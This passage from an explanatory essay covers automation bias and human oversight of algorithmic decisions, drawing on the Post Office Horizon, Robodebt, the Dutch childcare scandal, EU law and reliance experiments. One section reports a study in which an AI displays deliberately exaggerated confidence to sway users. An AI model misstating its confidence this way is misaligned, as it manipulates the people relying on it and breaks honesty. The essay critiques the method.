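According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been malfunctioning, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked. But that evidence is usually inside the system, and Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant without access is unlikely to obtain it. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster jailed in 2010, made several requests for more information about Horizon before her trial. The Post Office, which was prosecuting her, held the records and decided what to disclose.

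The presumption's contribution to the convictions is less certain than campaigners sometimes suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* supports reform, but its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. According to infolaw, the Post Office's failure to disclose documents was also partly responsible. The old law might not have saved the subpostmasters, because the Post Office was willing to assert in court that Horizon was wholly reliable and might have been willing to certify it too.

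Still, the old law put the burden in the right place. Section 69 made the prosecution show that the computer was working, as the legal commentator David Allen Green explains in *Computer says guilty* (2023). Someone at the Post Office or Fujitsu would have had to vouch for Horizon, and defence lawyers could have asked that person about the known faults. The barrister Paul Marshall argues in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* (2020) that the presumption does most harm when one side has far more information or money than the other. Most prosecutions are unequal in this way, and the Post Office's cases against village shopkeepers certainly were.

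Reform has been slow, partly because almost every prosecution now uses digital evidence. A rule that required proof for each text message and photograph could bring the courts to a halt. The ministry therefore suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts and automated fraud reports, and exempting material that a device merely records. It also wanted to exempt breathalyser readings, even though a breathalyser calculates its result. The large number of drink-driving cases seems to be part of the reason.

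In March 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Under her amendment (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), computer evidence would be admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Undisputed text messages would cause no delay. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, told the Lords that France, Germany and India demand more proof of reliability and that their criminal courts still function. He thought the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the presumption stayed in place.

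New procedural rules could help if they require early disclosure of error logs and known faults. Another peer, Baroness Kidron, asked in the same debate how people can contest a glitch without proper access to the system that produced it, and the new rules may not solve that problem. The problem also extends beyond Horizon. Lord Beamish told the House that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal in a case based on Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks, even though the government had agreed to compensate its victims (Parallel Parliament). In October the government announced an independent investigation into software that the Post Office used before Horizon.

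### Robodebt

Horizon's faults were hidden in its code, but anyone with a calculator could find the error in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019.

Unemployed Australians report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid a person over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

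For example, a woman might earn $12,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. She correctly reports about $923 a fortnight while she works and nothing afterwards. The scheme spreads the $12,000 over 26 fortnights and treats her as earning about $460 in each, including the 13 in which she had no income.

Under the rules for the main unemployment benefit in 2016, a claimant lost 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings between $104 and $254 and 60 cents for each dollar above that. With imaginary earnings of $460, the woman appears to have been overpaid by about $200 a fortnight:

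0.5 × (254 − 104) + 0.6 × (460 − 254) ≈ 199

Over 13 fortnights this comes to a debt of roughly $2,600, although she told the truth and received exactly what the law allowed. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight but fails for those with casual or seasonal jobs, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

The department had used averaging before, but its staff had also contacted employers to find out what people earned. Robodebt left that work to the claimants, who had to find payslips or bank statements that could be more than five years old. If they did not respond, the department used the averaged figure. Removing the staff checks let the department go from about 20,000 reviews a year to about 20,000 a week at the scheme's height. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at more than $1.7 billion,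 claimed from about 433,000 people.

The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, mostly describes decisions by people rather than deference to a machine. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that reached the Cabinet in 2015 did not mention the problem and indicated that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 tribunal members began ruling that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the question never reached a higher level, where a published ruling would have drawn attention to it. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and officials left its advice in draft.

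The officials who read such advice and carried on were not showing automation bias, because they had the evidence against the scheme and ignored it. Frontline staff also noticed the problem. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department to explain how the scheme was raising false debts, but it continued for more than two years.

The computer still mattered because it let the department repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times without asking hundreds of officials to sign letters they knew to be wrong. It also gave the debts an authority that an official's guess would have lacked. Many people paid because they assumed that a government computer with their tax records must be right, or because they could not prove otherwise. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government conceded in a November 2019 court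 case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and later refunded the money.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system. From 2013 it used a program that gave applications a risk score, and officials examined the ones with high scores. The main difference from Robodebt is that this program did not calculate the debts. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the program treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials who reviewed an application had no information about why its score was high.

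The Dutch officials knew that the model had selected a file as risky, and they could easily take that as a reason to look for fraud. Someone who looks hard enough through a year of childcare invoices will often find a missing signature. The British clerks who review benefit advances don't know whether a file was selected as risky, because their files include a random sample of low-risk requests.

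The penalty came from how people interpreted the law. If parents could not prove they had paid their small share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back, which could be more than €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. The judges deferred to an agency and a strict reading of a statute. A better algorithm would have changed which families suffered without making the penalty fairer. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

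### A right to a human decision

One legal answer is to require that a person make the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that another law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. These decisions still require safeguards, which for contract and consent include the right to human review and to contest the decision. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but a 2025 law allows most such decisions if similar safeguards are in place.

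EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an agency can claim that a human decided even if an official clicks "approve" after every recommendation. European regulators say that the human's involvement has to be meaningful, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court looked at how far the human defers to the score, which matters more than whether a human is present, and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend.

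Article 22 would have been useful against Robodebt, which issued debts with little or no human involvement. It would have helped the subpostmasters much less, because auditors, investigators, prosecutors, judges and juries all took part in their cases, and the resulting decisions clearly count as human in law.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, deals more directly with the human role. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, including many that assess benefit claims, exam answers and creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. This part of the Act was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2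 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, exams and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but making people aware of the bias is a modest remedy. In Skitka's flight experiments, warning students about automation errors only partly protected them. The Act may also miss some of the worst systems. It does not cover ordinary software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not cover an accounting package like Horizon or a program that divides an annual income by 26.

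### Does human oversight work?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that most of them require oversight that people cannot provide. Experiments show that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they intervene. He adds that the policies can do harm by making a faulty system seem acceptable. An agency can point to the official who makes the final decision, and the vendor can say that its product only gives advice. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame for a system they did not choose.

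Real oversight is also expensive. Spending half an hour on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly reviews would take 10,000 hours a week, which would require about 270 full-time staff. An agency that automated the work to save on staff has a strong incentive to allow only thirty seconds per review.

One can reply that taking the humans out would be worse. Human review does correct some mistakes, and an appeal differs from the tasks in most of the experiments because the affected person can supply new information. A reviewer who sees the woman's 13 payslips needs no special skill at detecting algorithmic errors. The tribunal members who ruled against averaging in 2017 show that independent people with time to consider a case can get it right.

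But the same rulings support Green on a more important point, because the reviewers could correct outputs but had no power to stop the machine. They cancelled individual debts while the scheme went on sending out letters for more than two years, and most people who received a false debt never appealed. Green would keep the human reviewers, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it effectively, before they introduce it. The public could then review and reject the proposal. This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the machine, as section 69 once did in the English courts. It would be slower, and might sometimes delay a program that is better than the officials it replaces. That delay seems worth accepting where a mistake can put someone in prison or take away their income, but it is harder to justify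 for a program that sorts the post.

### The exam grades of 2020

The public does not always accept a machine's decision, even when the authorities do. In 2020 England cancelled its A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, expected teachers to be generous, so it used an algorithm that relied mainly on the rankings and each school's results in earlier years.

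For a large class, the algorithm in effect calculated how many of each grade the school should get and assigned them by rank. If one in 20 chemistry pupils at a school had usually failed, the pupil ranked last that year was likely to fail, however good her work was. A brilliant pupil at a school that had never had a top grade was unlikely to receive one. Very small classes had too little data for this method, so their pupils received the grades their teachers had estimated. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

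When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Teenagers protested outside the Department for Education, some chanting obscenities about the algorithm. On 17 August the government gave way and let pupils use their teachers' estimate if it was higher.

The subpostmasters took nearly twenty years to win in court, while the pupils won in four days. The pupils had several advantages. They all received their results on the same morning and could compare them, whereas many subpostmasters believed for years that they were the only ones with a problem. Each pupil also had an alternative grade from a teacher who knew them. Nobody suspected the pupils of a crime, and their parents were a large group of voters.

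The pupils may not have got more accurate grades. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, so many of the teachers' estimates must have been too high. Ofqual's algorithm kept the national distribution much closer to normal, but some pupils lost university places because of how other people had done at the same school. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed "a mutant algorithm", although his own government had asked Ofqual to keep grades in line with previous years.

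## What keeps reliance in line with accuracy

England's pupils could compare the algorithm's grade with their teacher's, but most people who take a system's advice have no second answer to compare it with. Researchers have therefore tried changing how systems give advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts most of these remedies into those that push people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Feedback and payment for right answers also make people more selective about which advice they follow, but an office can provide these only if it knows the right answers.

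### Committing to an answer first

A cognitive forcing step interrupts people so they think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some people had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

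| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. By these figures, people's accuracy on the meals that the AI got right must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. This loss roughly cancelled out the gain on the meals that the AI got wrong, because the AI was wrong a quarter of the time. If it had been wrong only a tenth of the time and people had behaved the same way, the forcing steps would have lowered overall accuracy by two or three percentage points.

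People also found the system more complex with a forcing step, and they resisted wrong advice best in the versions they liked and trusted least. Those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from the forcing step. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers that named both the right ingredient and its best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

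The experiment could not show which of the three steps worked best, and later work suggests that committing to an answer before seeing advice is not enough. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from law school entrance tests, then see a language model's advice and answer again. The researchers made the advice wrong half the time and presented it in four ways. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the advice.

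| Form of the advice | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Even after committing to a first answer, people followed more than half of the wrong advice. This did less harm than it seems, because only 36% of first answers were right and many people swapped one wrong answer for another.

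The reminder was the only version that seemed to reduce both kinds of error. But its advantage was barely statistically significant, and it did not reappear when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Adding the word "Verify" to messages made no clear difference in Skitka's flight experiments, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent warning.

Forcing can also fail in more serious work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

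### When explanations help

Explaining an AI's answers can make people less likely to catch its mistakes, even though explanations ought to help them notice bad reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people classified reviews of beers and books as positive or negative, or answered logic questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and its confidence raised this to 89%, and with an explanation added it was 88%. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions, though not on the book reviews.

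*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people agreed with a language model more often when it explained its answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the model was wrong and explained itself, only 17% of people's answers were correct, fewer than when it gave no explanation.

An explanation usually gives reasons for a single answer, and people who do not follow those reasons closely learn only that the system has some. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat explanations as a general sign of competence.

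People can read too much into other details in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of photographs with an assessment of specifications. The researchers chose cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. People who could see that the assessments agreed followed the AI more, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Participants could reasonably expect agreement to indicate accuracy, as it often would outside the experiment, but by the same reasoning they should have been warier when the assessments disagreed.

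Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the exit from a maze with an AI's help. Some people saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares). People given the same route as a list of directions ("left, left, up"), which was harder to follow, over-relied more than those who saw it highlighted. Larger rewards for right answers also reduced over-reliance.

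In the earlier example of the worker checking shipping orders, an explanation that cut the check from two minutes to 30 seconds without making it less effective would make checking worthwhile even if only one order in 480 had an error, rather than one in 120.

However, every wrong route in the maze had a visible flaw, whereas a language model's argument for a wrong diagnosis may not have one. Checking each claim in the argument may take a doctor as long as making the diagnosis unaided.

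### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence figure can help people decide when to follow a system if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a system is right 84% of the time, and a person working alone has an 80% chance of being right on any question. The system reports 95% confidence in half its answers and 73% in the rest, and both figures are accurate. A person who follows it only when it reports 95% confidence, and answers alone otherwise, will be right 87.5% of the time, which is better than either the person or the system alone.

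The rise to 89% on the beer reviews shows that real people can make similar gains. But the researchers had corrected the AI's confidence scores to match its accuracy, and participants learned after every review whether they had been right. In the meal experiment, which gave no such feedback, telling people the AI's confidence when it was low made no clear difference.

Another difficulty is that a language model's confidence in its wording may not match the accuracy of its answer. The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested marked words the model had chosen with low confidence. Such words can appear in a correct answer when several synonyms would fit, and a false answer may contain none of them. People who saw the highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. They followed less of the wrong advice, and apparently less of the right advice too.

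### Letting people change the answer

Forcing steps mainly address over-reliance, while giving people control over a system's output addresses under-reliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2018 that people were more willing to use a model when they could slightly adjust its predictions.

Bohlen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 280 people, who predicted how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour. Participants knew that the model's average error was about 80 bicycles. One group had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and working alone, and 51% chose the model. In a second group, where people who chose the model could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose it. A third group always saw the predictions and could change them freely.

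| | Average error, in bicycles |
|---|---|
| Model's predictions unchanged, or work alone | 128 |
| Adjustments of up to 50, or work alone | 110 |
| Any adjustment allowed | 100 |

All three groups did worse than the model, so people given complete freedom would have done better on average by leaving the model's predictions alone. Of the 68 people who did beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions. Small adjustments seem to have done little harm. If people who worked alone had the same average error in the first two groups, that error was about 180 bicycles, compared with about 85 for people who adjusted the model's predictions by up to 50. Being able to adjust the predictions therefore added about five bicycles to each user's error, but each extra person who used the model because of this option reduced their error by more than 90.

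The researchers also showed half the participants graphs of how the model used factors such as temperature and wind. Among participants who had to choose, 64% of those who had seen the graphs picked the model, compared with 60% of those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them.

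### Exaggerating to be believed

If people predictably give good advice too little weight, a system can compensate by overstating it, as Asimov's Machines supposedly did with disobedient executives. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested a version of this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which period a painting came from, by marking their answer and their confidence on a single sliding scale. They then saw advice marked on the same scale and could move their own mark. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, which stood in for an AI.

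In a first round, people changed their response only about half the time. The researchers used this data to train a model that predicted whether a person would respond to advice and how far they would move. They then searched for the way of restating the advice's confidence that would produce the best final answers, according to the model. If the true confidence is *c*, the restated figure is:

displayed confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(αL + β)), where L = ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

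Here α controls how steeply the displayed confidence rises with the true confidence, and β adds a fixed boost, but neither changes the recommended answer. With both set to 1, a true confidence of 60% is displayed as 80%, and 90% as 96%.

In a test on British participants, final answers were 5.2 percentage points more accurate with the exaggerated confidence than with the honest one. The gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for identifying cities from photographs. But the advice was much more accurate than the people receiving it, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. It was right about 90% of the paintings, while people in the first round had been right about 64% unaided. Exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive, so it cannot help anyone tell good advice from bad.

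The system gives people a confidence figure its designers know is false, and people use that figure for more than choosing an answer. A doctor who reads 80% may treat a patient without the second test she might have ordered at 60%. One could defend the exaggeration by arguing that an honest 60% also misleads people if they treat it as worthless, and that the figure is meant to improve their decisions. The method also assumes that users will not notice the exaggeration and start discounting it. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users, and say the method is not suitable for practical use.

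A system can also adapt to its users by learning when advice is likely to improve a particular person's decision and withholding it otherwise. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) describe such systems in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They tested how 455 people reacted to withheld advice over eight personal finance decisions. For some participants, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two.

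Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% of those with whom the AI had sometimes stayed silent accepted its later advice, compared with 38% of those it had always advised. Among the other participants, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-rated experts also became less receptive over time if the AI always advised them, possibly because they got tired of weighing its suggestions against their own views.

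The comparison may make the quieter AI look better than it is. Twice in the first six decisions, the other version recommended a particular good option regardless of what the person had chosen, so it sometimes told people to swap one good answer for another. The description of the quieter AI was also misleading. Participants read that it advised when its input was judged to be beneficial, but the researchers had chosen at random when it would stay silent. A real system could follow the stated rule.

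### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. They compared performance using *g*, which is nearly the same as Cohen's *d*. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

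Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate this:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, human oversight improves accuracy least where the machine is much better than the person overseeing it, although lawmakers may have other reasons to require oversight.

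In October 2026, the same team published a larger analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the data, producing 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again outperformed people alone (0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the agents' mistakes may remain. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. The shortfall could grow as AI improves, even if people use AI just as sensibly, because AI would outperform people in more of the experiments.

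Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Those gains do not necessarily mean that people caught more of the AI's mistakes. If explanations make people agree more with the AI whether it is right or wrong, they will raise accuracy whenever the AI is usually more accurate than the people using it.

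Dividing the work between people and AI is more promising. In more than 95% of the systems in the first analysis, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. In the second, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. Dividing the work spares people from judging answers they can't judge well, but it may also leave nobody checking the AI's part.

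### Checking the answer instead of trusting the source

Sometimes people can accept an answer without deciding how far to trust the system that produced it. If an AI reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers, and it does not matter how the AI found them.

A computer-checked proof does the same for mathematics that few people can follow. The AI writes its proof in a formal language, and a separate program, such as Lean, checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. A false step fails the check whether the AI was careless or trying to deceive. Mathematicians still have to trust the checker, but its core is small compared with an AI, and they can examine it once and use it for every proof. They also have to make sure the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, a correct proof that a benefits program never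 pays more than the legal maximum doesn't show that the program pays the right people.

Bo and colleagues argue that the best interventions help people verify advice, without necessarily making the whole system transparent. Many decisions about people have parts that can be checked. For example, payslips could be used to check the debts that Robodebt calculated.

Someone who has to act on a prediction about a person usually cannot check it first. Even afterwards, a single outcome says little about its accuracy. If a program gives a prisoner a 70% chance of reoffending and he does not reoffend, the forecast may still have been good. Testing it takes a record of many similar cases, and the decisions themselves can leave gaps in that record. A lender, for example, does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of them, but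 a parole board could hardly release prisoners at random for the same purpose.
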